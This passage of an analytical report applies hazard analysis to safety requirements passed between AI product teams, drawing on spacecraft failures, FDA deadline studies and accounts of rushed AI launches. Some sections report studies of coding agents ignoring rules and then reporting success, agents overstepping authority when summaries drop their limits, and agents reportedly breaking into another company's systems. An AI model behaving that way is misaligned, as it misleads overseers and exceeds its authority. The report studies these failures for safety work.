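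**Everyone assumes that launch dates take precedence.** The guideline lists this among teams' default assumptions, so nobody may have explicitly decided it. The assumption does not fully explain why a requirement is late, but it explains why lateness is dangerous. If the product team stopped work until the requirements arrived, it would lose time and money but would not put harmful pictures into the training data.

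Leveson and Thomas warn that the most common mistake in this step is to list such factors separately. A list that reads "queue, context, policy, deadline" does not show how they combine. For the school product, a full loss scenario might run as follows:

The product team asks for filtering requirements without saying that the product is for schools. The responsible ML team already has several reviews waiting and no policy of prioritising products for children, so the request goes to the back of the queue. When filtering is due to start, no requirements have arrived. The product team assumes that the launch date cannot move, so it reuses the filters from its last product, which was for adults. These filters leave images of graphic violence in the training data.

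Nobody in this account broke a rule, and several small changes would have changed the outcome. For example, if the product team had mentioned schools in its request, someone might have moved the review forward or at least questioned the old filters. An analyst can take the scenario to both teams and ask which parts could happen there. The teams can answer that more easily than a general question about whether communication is good.

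### The missing feedback in model integration

During model integration, the product team does not see the output classifier's results. On the researchers' map, the product team works only on the image model, while the responsible ML team designs the classifiers. Rismani and colleagues list this missing feedback as a possible cause of wrong limits on the image model.

The PHASE guideline discusses the missing feedback among the unsafe control actions, but missing feedback is not a command, so it fits better among the causes. The unsafe control action is the product team's choice of limits. The guideline describes a product team that restricts colours or shapes because it worries about legal trouble or the company's reputation. Without the classifier's results, that team could not tell whether the extra restriction prevented any unsafe pictures or only frustrated users. The team might also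 restrict the model too little because it does not know how many unsafe pictures the classifier has to stop.

The guideline mentions two other causes of old thresholds, a lack of time and a lack of the technical knowledge needed to change a component already built into the product. A reminder to update the threshold would not help if the responsible ML team does not know how.

### When a correct requirement has no effect

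The PHASE guideline's instructions for this step cover only the causes of unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas also ask why a correct action might fail to take effect. An analyst who relies on PHASE alone could therefore miss the case where a requirement is complete and on time but the product team never applies it. The problem might still appear elsewhere in the analysis, as the product team's failure to design a filter, but the analyst would then have to notice that a requirement for that filter existed.

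In machinery, a command may not reach the part that should carry it out, the part may not respond, or a conflicting command may override the first. Similar failures can occur between teams. The responsible ML team may put its requirements in a document that the engineers never open. A product manager may read the requirements but not assign the work to anyone. An executive may tell the product team to launch on the planned date, and the team may drop the filter to do so.

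Leveson and Thomas also describe controllers that wrongly assume an earlier command worked, which is especially likely when there is no feedback to show that it failed. A responsible ML team can make the same mistake if it sends its requirements, hears nothing back and marks the review as complete.

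## Tracing safety requirements from team to team

A safety requirement usually starts with someone who understands a hazard and ends as a setting that somebody else chooses. In between, it may pass through a policy document, a planning meeting and an engineer's task list, and people rewrite it each time. An analyst can find where a requirement became incomplete by comparing its successive versions.

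### Following one requirement

In the image generator for schools, one requirement might travel like this:

| Who has the requirement | Their version of it |
|---|---|
| A child-safety specialist in the responsible ML team | Pupils aged 7 to 11 must not see realistic pictures of serious injuries, even when they ask about wars or accidents for a lesson |
| The author of the responsible ML team's requirements document | The product must not show graphic violence to children |
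| The product manager | Turn on the violence filter |
| The engineer | Violence filter on, threshold at the default of 0.8 |

Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, so nobody has a reason to object. But the final version no longer mentions the pupils' ages or accidents, which a violence filter may not cover. If the filter's makers chose 0.8 with adults in mind, the specialist's knowledge did not affect the number.

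An analyst can start with a hazard to find requirements that never reached anyone who could act on them, or with a setting to check whether it has a requirement behind it. Asked why a filter threshold is 0.8, the engineer may answer that it was the default, which is a finding. In its software handbook, NASA asks reviewers to confirm that a project has tested the values of the safety-critical data, rules and scripts it loads, as well as analysing the design. A filter threshold is one such value, and the code around it can pass all its own tests even when the threshold is wrong.

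At each handover, the analyst compares the two documents and talks to both people. It helps to ask the recipient what the requirement is for before showing them the sender's version, since people tend to agree with an explanation they have just read. For the Mars Polar Lander, comparing the documents would have been enough to find the omission, because the prohibition was in the system requirements but not in the software specification.

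The finished trail should connect each harm with someone able to prevent it. Rismani and colleagues count this connection among the main benefits of using STPA on AI. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say that every constraint a developer decides to enforce needs at least one controller. A requirement does not meet this condition if its trail ends in a document that no person or program acts on.

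### What a complete requirement contains

A complete requirement has six parts. The figures in this example are illustrative, and choosing real ones requires judging how much harm is tolerable.

| Part | In the school product |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The product shows a pupil a realistic picture of a serious injury |
| Context of use | Pupils aged 7 to 11 use it in class, often for lessons on wars or accidents, and the teacher cannot watch every screen |
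| Measurable limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts on these subjects produce such a picture, and at least 95 in 100 harmless history prompts still produce a picture |
| Owner | A named member of the responsible ML team keeps the requirement up to date and receives the test results |
| Check | Before launch, two reviewers judge the pictures from at least 3,000 test prompts written by teachers |
| Event that makes it obsolete | The product team changes the image model or the filter, or decides to sell to a different age group |

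Stating the hazard and context alongside a safety requirement helps readers notice when a shortened version is no longer adequate. For example, an engineer who knows that seven-year-olds will ask about car crashes can see that a violence filter may not be enough.

The limit needs two figures because a filter that blocked everything would satisfy the first one. The limit also determines how many test prompts the check needs. If the product fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent test prompts reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A product that fails on exactly 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through 300 test prompts without a failure about 74 per cent of the time, and through 3,000 about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 clean results are weak evidence that the product meets this limit. Even 3,000 are reassuring only if the test prompts resemble what pupils will type.

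Reviewing a requirement whenever a named event occurs is safer than relying on an annual review alone, since a new model may arrive the month after the review. The product team will usually hear about such a change first, so the requirement should oblige that team to tell the requirement's owner.

### What studies of handovers have found

In 1993, Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL, published a study of 87 safety-related software errors on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. She asked what was wrong in the program, what human error had caused it, and what flaw in the process had made that error likely.

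*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study with the same title, reports that in about half the errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. These errors occurred mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related ones involved a missing requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and much less from poor communication within a team.

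Testing caught these errors, so the ones it missed may have had other causes. Both spacecraft are also decades old. Still, the study traces individual safety-related errors back to the handover that led to them, which research on AI teams has rarely done. Lutz recommended that projects "modularize responsibility" without modularising communication, so that each team can own its part of the system but still shares what it knows about hazards with the other teams.

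*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is the closest study for machine learning. The researchers interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about products already in use or planned for release. Just over half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning, and most were deliberately recruited from outside the largest technology companies. Model teams often received only sparse requirements and had to guess at the intentions behind them. The requirements they received rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Only two people on model teams reported receiving any requirement about fairness, and nine interviewees said that fairness was not yet a concern for them.

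Nahar and colleagues spoke to few managers and no clients, and at several organisations they heard from only one person. They sent a draft to the interviewees, and the ten who replied all broadly agreed with it. The interviews predate most of today's generative products, so the figures on fairness are probably out of date.

More recent work suggests that companies have improved but the handover remains difficult. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Since about 2023, companies have created more specialist roles and made documentation more routine. But more than 100 of the papers describe policies, guidelines or tools too abstract to apply to development work. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can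 use, and engineers struggle to explain test results to colleagues without technical training. In STPA's terms, the control action (the instructions) and the feedback (the test results) can both lose content between the same two teams.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence that practitioners in many companies encounter this problem, but not of how often it harms anyone.

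### How requirements lose their content

Sometimes nobody states the requirement. A model team may receive only some data and the goal of predicting something accurately, which had caused trouble for several of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees. When nobody set requirements for a model's speed or its capacity to serve many users, the problems appeared only after the team tried to build the model into the product or run it. A missing safety requirement can go unnoticed for longer, because the product may work well until a particular user exposes the problem.

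Teams can also receive a requirement without its context. One interviewee's model team did not know which setting the model was for, so it could not decide which data to include. The same interviewee described data collectors who worked from a questionnaire and did not always get an overview of the project. Without that overview, collectors can follow their instructions and still collect the wrong data.

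Turning a requirement into something measurable may weaken it. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners who wanted to reduce gender bias removed sex from the data. That change is easy to verify, but other details, such as job history, can still reveal a person's sex, so the model's decisions may be as unequal as before. Vague wording encourages this kind of substitution. Software developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) answered questions about "AI safety" in terms of their own engineering problems, such as invented facts and privacy leaks. A team with that outlook, if told to "make it safe", might fix only the failures it already measures.

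Teams also inherit requirements from older products, as with reused filter thresholds. The best-known case is the Ariane 5 rocket, described by Easterbrook (2005). Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where analysis had shown that a certain value could not physically grow too large for the software to store. The engineers therefore left out protection against this, partly to save processing capacity, and later thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. On Ariane 5 the value did grow too large, and the guidance unit shut down and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. Nobody had recorded with the software that its reuse depended on the value staying within the Ariane 4 limit.

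Replacing a model can make a requirement out of date even when the product looks the same. Hong and colleagues analysed an app that recommends hiking trails, in which a language model fetches trail data from an outside service. In one of their loss scenarios, data scientists upgrade the model because they trust the new version to be better, without checking how it works with that service. The requirement and test result still on file then describe a model that is no longer in use.

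Finally, a team may never confirm that it has met the requirement. The Mars Climate Orbiter failed a few months before the Polar Lander. Its project had a software interface specification and a well-defined testing process, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. But the investigation board found that developers had not used the specification properly or fully verified the interface, and the software supplied values in the wrong units. Monitoring can also go unchecked. Hong and colleagues designed a dashboard for the trail app, then realised that nothing in their design ensured anyone would look at it. Confirmation is even harder with language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who build products on these models, describes evaluation as a major bottleneck, with teams reinventing solutions in isolation.

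### Why machine learning makes this harder

A model learns part of its behaviour from data, not from written instructions. A team that wants a filter to recognise "serious injury" typically trains it on labelled pictures, so in practice the labellers decide what counts as a serious injury. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees reported that different labelling companies, given the same unclear specification, disagreed widely about the labels. The labelling instructions are therefore part of the safety requirement, and the analyst has to trace them too.

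Data can also change after everyone has agreed on the requirement. Interviewees described other teams altering shared data without warning, and most of the organisations had no monitoring to detect this. A filter retrained on the altered data might behave differently even if nobody had changed the requirements or the code.

Teams may also write a requirement before the model has the ability it needs to cover. Thirteen of the 28 organisations built the model first and designed a product around what it could do. Another 13 started from the product, and two developed both in parallel. The parallel approach caused fewer problems because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. But none of these approaches prepares a team for what the next model will be able to do. If an image model cannot draw legible words, nobody is likely to write a rule about written threats in pictures.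 If its successor can draw them, the product could show a child a written threat and still meet every requirement.

Models also meet some requirements that nobody has written down, which hides the gap. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They left different requirements out of the prompts and measured how often the models met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather, this fell to 22.9 per cent. That is worrying because many safety requirements are also conditional.

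This unprompted good behaviour can easily disappear when a model is updated. When the researchers replaced one version of a model with another, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update in 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support when the prompt did not ask for it. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025 and did not focus on safety, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current products. But it does show how a product team can honestly report that the old model never had a problem, even when the new one does.

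### The objection that no requirement is ever complete

An engineer might reply that complete requirements are impossible because nobody can foresee everything a system will encounter, and there is good evidence for this. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) analysed 463 reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Of the 218 test reports that concerned flight software, 46 involved missing or incomplete requirements, as did 11 of the 44 from spacecraft in flight. Four of those 11 arose because hardware had failed or degraded, and the other seven followed unusual events, such as a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. It is hard to see how anyone could have written all of these requirements before launch.

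A more modest but still useful standard is that the requirement includes what people know, records what they know is missing, and names someone responsible for each gap. If nobody has tested the school product with prompts in languages other than English, the requirement can record this, name the person who will arrange the tests, and have the product refuse such prompts until the tests are done. Without the named person and the temporary limit, the record would only be a disclaimer. Lutz and Mikulski also advise fixing a newly discovered problem in software when an error would be serious, because expecting users to avoid the situation is overly optimistic. For the school product, this means blocking prompts in untested languages instead of asking teachers to watch for them.

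This does not deal with gaps that nobody has noticed. To find those, Lutz and Mikulski recommend studying cases where correct behaviour surprises people. In one test, an engineer sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but the unit carried them out when it restarted, as its specification required. The researchers found 26 test reports where the project had changed nothing even though the same misunderstanding could recur in flight. At an AI developer, a tester might see a disturbing picture that breaks no rule and close the report as "working as intended". If the report went to the requirement's owner instead, the owner could notice a missing clause before a pupil sees such a picture.

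### Handing requirements to AI agents

AI agents now write much of the code at leading developers, so the last recipient of a requirement is often an agent. Developers commonly put an agent's standing rules in an instruction file. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) treats such instructions as a new kind of requirements document and proposes automatic checks of whether they define success, name the behaviour that is out of bounds and require a verification step. These checks could find a missing clause but would not detect a wrong limit in an existing one.

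An agent can also receive a rule and not apply it. According to *ContextCov* (2026), the agent may not attend to the rule while it writes code, or it may prioritise matching the style of the surrounding code or finishing the task quickly. The agent's own report may not reveal the problem. In one test in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software ignored a policy that days off must be consecutive, then reported success. *ContextCov* turns written rules into executable checks, which give the developer feedback that does not depend on the agent's report.

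Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in long sessions stop obeying prohibitions while still following instructions to act. Repeating the prohibitions at intervals restored compliance. Suppose a developer tells an agent to log its work and never to forward customer data. The agent might start forwarding the data but keep logging its work, and an operator who checks only that the log is up to date would not notice.

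Long sessions create another handover, because software often condenses the earlier part of a session into a summary for the agent to continue from. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares summaries that keep the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that omit them. Agents never overstepped when the limits were kept, but did so 87 per cent of the time when they were omitted. One summary kept the goal of restoring a failed service and noted that an earlier version was available, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The Mars Polar Lander's software specification had the same kind of omission. Agents could overstep only when an effective but unauthorised action was available, so 87 per cent is not an estimate of how often they overstep in ordinary work.

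Copying every requirement into the agent's instructions may not help. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19 per cent as they added more requirements to a prompt, although newer models may be less affected. A sensible compromise is to keep the full requirement in the project's records and give the agent the parts that matter for its task, always including the prohibitions, while still checking the work against the full requirement.

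People also use AI to write the requirements. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) examines 15 uses of AI by eight product owners at XITASO, a medium-sized software engineering firm. When nobody reviews these documents, they don't record the reasons behind them, a problem the study calls "intent debt". An engineer who later wants to relax such a requirement may find no one who knows which hazard it was meant to prevent. Whoever approves an AI-written safety requirement should therefore record the hazard it should prevent before passing it on.

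## Testing whether the launch schedule leaves time for safety work

A complete safety requirement is no use if the product launches before anyone can implement it. The analyst therefore has to compare the launch schedule with the time safety work actually takes at the company, including the time to fix any problems found in testing.

### How a fixed date leads to an unsafe action

An executive who sets a launch date constrains every team working on the product, so setting the date is a control action. It can lead to harm in three ways.

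The safety requirements may arrive after the design is settled. The product team can't wait for them without delaying the launch, so it starts filtering or training on schedule. Meeting the requirements later would mean undoing finished work, and the responsible ML team may accept something weaker, such as an output filter on a model that has already learned from violent pictures.

Tests may also be cut, because they usually come last. If data collection overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't move, the remaining work, which by then is mostly testing, loses two weeks. This can happen even when everyone thinks testing is important. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that time pressure appears to be most common in quality assurance. Rearranging a project's internal schedule did not help if the final deadline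 stayed the same.

The tests may also run in full but find a serious fault when it has become hard to postpone the launch. Two months before launch, someone can be assigned to fix the fault, but by the final week the company may have announced the date and promised the product to customers. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) describes an imbalance at government agencies. Everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A manager deciding whether to postpone a launch faces much the same imbalance.

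The analyst should find out which of these happened, or could happen, before recommending a longer schedule. Extra testing time helps a team whose tests were cut, but not one whose tests were adequate and whose unsafe control action was approving the launch afterwards.

### How long a review takes when the team is busy

Long waits in a review queue can delay requirements, and they begin well before a team receives more work than it can do. The following figures are hypothetical.

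Suppose a responsible ML team can finish an average of *μ* = 4 reviews a week and receives an average of *λ* requests a week. Requests arrive at random, some reviews take much longer than others, and the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time from request to finished review is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks, and the chance of waiting more than *t* weeks for a finished review is e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

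| Requests per week | Mean time to completion | Reviews that take over two weeks | Notice needed for a 90% chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 week | 14% | 2.3 weeks |
| 3.6 | 2.5 weeks | 45% | 5.8 weeks |
| 3.8 | 5 weeks | 67% | 11.5 weeks |

Requests rise by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, and the mean time becomes five times as long. Even at 3.8 requests a week the team has a little spare capacity, so a manager who looks only at weekly averages may see no problem. Waits build up because the team cannot save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

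Real queues differ from this model in several ways. The figures are long-run averages, and at 3.8 requests a week a team that began with no backlog would take years to approach them. Product teams may send many requests at once before a big event, which makes the waits longer. Reviewers can take urgent requests first, which delays the others. They can also keep up by reviewing less thoroughly, which keeps the queue short but makes the requirements worse. The model is mainly useful for showing that a small increase in work can cause a large delay. An analyst studying an actual company should collect the dates on which requests arrived and reviews finished, and check whether reviews became shorter when the team was busy.

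These times can then go into the plan for a particular product. For example, the image generator for schools launches on 1 September. Suppose that filtering the data takes two weeks, training four, the final tests two, and fixing faults and testing again three more. Filtering then has to start 11 weeks before launch. If the product team asks for its requirements 13 weeks before launch, which looks generous on a plan that shows only the launch date, the responsible ML team has two weeks to provide them. At 3.6 requests a week, there is a 45 per cent chance that the requirements will be late. The product team would have to ask almost 17 weeks before launch to have a 90 per cent chance of receiving them in time.

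The three weeks for fixing and retesting are the easiest to leave out, but a plan without them works only if the product passes the first time. The analyst can ask the product manager what happens if it doesn't. If the manager says the launch would be postponed, the analyst can ask who would postpone it and whether anyone has ever postponed a launch.

### What a shorter test misses

The calculation used earlier for test prompts also shows how shortening a test raises the chance of missing a failure. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously once in 1,000 conversations and reviewers can judge 300 test conversations a day. A ten-day test covers 3,000 conversations and has a 5 per cent chance of missing the failure entirely. Cutting the test to five days raises that chance more than fourfold, to 22 per cent, and cutting it to one day raises it to 74 per cent. If users hold a million conversations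 a day after launch, the failure will occur about a thousand times daily.

A short test can also find the failure without showing how often it happens. In 3,000 conversations, the testers would expect to see it about three times, which is enough to take it seriously but too few to measure its frequency. After the engineers attempt a repair, the team needs a second test about as large as the first, with even less time left before the launch.

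Software can now run and grade thousands of test conversations in the time a person takes to read a few, so the number of days spent on testing is a less reliable measure of thoroughness than it used to be. Automation saves less time on deciding what to test for, settling disputed results and repairing the product. If a company says that automation has shortened its tests, the analyst should ask how long those other tasks now take. A launch rule that requires a minimum testing period would do little for safety if the team spent the whole period running tests and none of it on repairs.

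### What drug approvals reveal about deadlines

The best natural experiments on deadlines and safety come from drug regulation, where researchers can compare each drug's approval date with what happened to patients afterwards. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the agency had to meet review deadlines for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing some of the money.

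The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues found that among priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak moved too, although the drop after it was less clear.

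It is harder to tell whether the hurried approvals were less safe. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that they were, but the FDA found mistakes in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning on the label, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. The original paper had given 14 and 3 per cent. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that others were missing from the FDA's own records.

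Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections matter a lot. The 2012 study, which covered 337 drugs, had the same problem. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. But the reported standard errors give a range of about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal figure, so the study is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

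Even the direction of the link is in dispute. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study using data they regarded as clean and more explanatory factors, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the paper is partly the regulator's own reply, though that does not make it wrong.

Another objection is that more time might not have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that reviewers apparently could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises near the end of a review, when officials write the drug's label and consult outside advisers. A rushed official could approve a drug that deserves approval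 but give doctors an inadequate warning. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. Carpenter and colleagues describe this mechanism as plausible but have not tested it.

The dispute is about approvals made near a deadline, not about whether faster review made drugs more dangerous overall. On the latter question, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Nardinelli was also an author of this study. The law funded more staff as well as setting deadlines, so reviews could have improved in general and still suffered in the last weeks before a deadline.

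Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines that no law had set. They found that drug regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea made almost 19 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for the other months. They knew of no regulator with a formal calendar-year target, and the FDA counts its output by a year that ends in September. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in the Asian countries. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

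Drugs approved in December later attracted about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The pattern was stronger in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December. Cohen and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the result held after they allowed for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. Drug companies also did not seem to be timing their riskiest applications for a lax December review, since American drugs whose applications fell due in December were no more dangerous than others. The excess appeared only among those approved in December.

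This study is more convincing than earlier work on how hurry affects safety because it uses more drugs and countries. However, reports of adverse effects record suspicions, and doctors and patients fail to report many cases. The American result for December is only weakly significant with the fullest set of controls. The researchers could not properly test safety for the week before Lunar New Year because they had no reports of adverse effects from Asia.

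The December finding gives analysts at an AI developer a reason to ask people which dates they are working towards, as well as reading the dates in the plan. The end of a quarter, a company's annual conference or a rival's expected release could each have the same effect. A large company with many launches could also run the comparison on itself by checking whether approvals bunch before certain dates and whether those products had more incidents later. With only a dozen launches, a difference as large as 15 per cent against 5 could easily go unnoticed or appear by chance.

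Deadline pressure may well be stronger at an AI developer than at the FDA, because the developer approves its own product and earns money from the launch, while the FDA reviews other companies' products. But a developer can often change or withdraw an online product within hours. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving regulators a similar second chance by holding drugs approved in the year-end rush for another review in January, before they go on sale.

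### How software teams respond to time pressure

The evidence on deadlines is less one-sided in software development, which is closer to the work of AI companies. Kuutila and colleagues compared studies that had measured outcomes in companies or experiments. Nine studies found that time pressure reduced quality and three found the opposite, though in two of those three the difference could easily be due to chance. Seven found that pressure improved efficiency, two found that it helped up to a point and then did harm, and two found that it reduced efficiency. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to medium pressure makes development more efficient.

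These totals count the direction of each result even when it was statistically weak, so they are only a rough guide. The researchers suspect that quality falls mainly because people spend less time on the work, so hurrying itself may be less harmful than it looks.

In one experiment on manual testing, hurried testers each found fewer defects than unhurried ones but found more per hour. The result suggests that a company could find 71 per cent more defects for the same total effort by pooling the work of several hurried testers. Somebody would have to sort out the duplicates, and the approach probably works less well for faults that take a tester weeks to learn to provoke. But if a launch date can't move, adding independent testers may catch some of the defects that a shorter test would miss.

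Time pressure's effects on communication matter more for coordination hazards. In a survey of 226 people, 75 per cent named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common one. A simulation model built from interviews assumes that hurried developers work harder but begin to leave out requirements, code reviews, tests and documentation. Another study reported less communication between developers and testers under time pressure. At an AI developer, the product team might stop telling the responsible ML team about product changes, which would leave that team testing against an old description.

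In one experiment in the review, participants under time pressure were more willing to report bad news. In another, they were less willing to continue a troubled project. An analyst should therefore not assume that staff near a deadline have kept quiet about problems. They may have spoken up to someone who had no authority to postpone the launch, or who had stopped listening. In a 19-month observational study of an internet start-up, quick decisions helped the company grow at first, but its board later came to value speed above sound judgement and dismissed justified objections.

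Management also affects how teams work under deadline pressure. In one survey, high pressure did not harm how teams worked together when they had strong leadership on timing, with interim milestones and coordinated tasks. At a large software company, teams that set aside periods with no assigned work were better at meeting their release dates. In an experiment on choosing software, people searched for information best when they were short of time and had to write down the reasons for their choice. Asking whoever approves a launch to write a page of reasons would take very little effort.

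A study at a telecommunications company attributed 40 per cent of all defects to time pressure. The share was 70 per cent for defects in which the program did the right job badly, but only 17 per cent for functions that were missing or wrong when compared with the requirements. This is only one company, but if AI developers are similar, postponing a launch will help much more with a hastily built filter than with a requirement that nobody communicated.

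### What employees have reported about AI launches

The public evidence about deadlines at AI companies comes mostly from employees and testers who spoke to journalists. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. The company replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

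Both sides could be right about the shorter tests, because automation can fit more test conversations into fewer days while experts get less time to explore an unfamiliar model. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped, which it automated, and how much time was left to fix problems.

A more recent account, and the most senior, comes from David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, which argues that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so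 busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Pusateri added that it was strengthening security in its testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The News International reported that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing. If so, test findings can still stop a launch at OpenAI.

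Writing the safety report for a launch requires gathering results from many teams, so Robinson was well placed to notice what arrived late. He was also arguing publicly for change and had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. His remark about sprinting concerns the time to change how the company works, not whether a particular model had too few tests, so a longer testing period would not address it.

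This testimony is good evidence that people close to the work felt rushed, and it gives an analyst specific questions to ask. But none of the accounts compares the length of testing with the faults that appeared after launch, so they cannot show that shorter tests caused harm. They also all concern one company, perhaps more because its employees talk to journalists than because it hurries most.

An analyst who works for a developer can test this better by recording, for every launch, when the team finished the final model, when someone approved it, which planned tests were not run, and which faults users found later. The analyst could also use those records to see whether the testing period shrinks a little with each launch, which is hard to see from any single schedule.

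### The case for launching early

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment": releasing a product, looking for problems in use and improving the safeguards in response. The best argument for it is that some faults are too rare to find in tests before release. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations will miss it 97 per cent of the time. Cutting the test to 300 makes almost no difference, since it raises that figure only to 99.7 per cent. But over a million conversations, users will encounter the failure about ten times. They will also type things that no tester would have thought of. The FDA's economists similarly concluded that the review data did not show which drugs would later cause trouble.

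Delay can also do harm. Cohen and colleagues point out that if drug regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm despite the extra adverse effects, because patients get a useful drug. They could not measure those benefits, so they don't claim to know whether the December rush is bad on balance. Further testing of a beneficial AI product, such as a reliable warning of sepsis in premature infants, also leaves doctors without it for longer.

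Robinson objects that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing in scale as AI systems become more capable. His example is OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He would rather AI developers worked like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot lead to disaster.

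How much weight each argument deserves depends on the failure. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should be tested for before release, since 3,000 test conversations would reveal it 95 per cent of the time without exposing any users. For rare faults that do little damage, such as the school product refusing to draw a harmless history prompt, it makes sense to monitor real use. The argument for early release is weakest when a fault is rare and its harm is irreversible. Tests will probably miss it, and the first sign of it in use may be the harm itself. More testing time only partly solves this problem, so the developer also has to limit what the product can do, for example by denying an agent access to other people's systems.

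Releasing a product to everybody at once also gives up much of the benefit of iterative deployment, because all the users have met the fault by the time the first reports come in. A release to a few schools would reveal the same common problems while exposing far fewer children to them. The analyst should check that somebody is reading the reports from those schools, that this person can withdraw the product or reach someone who can, and that the plan allows time to act on the reports before more schools join. If the company has already announced when the other schools will get the product, a serious fault in the first few will again be found when stopping is difficult.

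## Checking shared decisions and gradual drift

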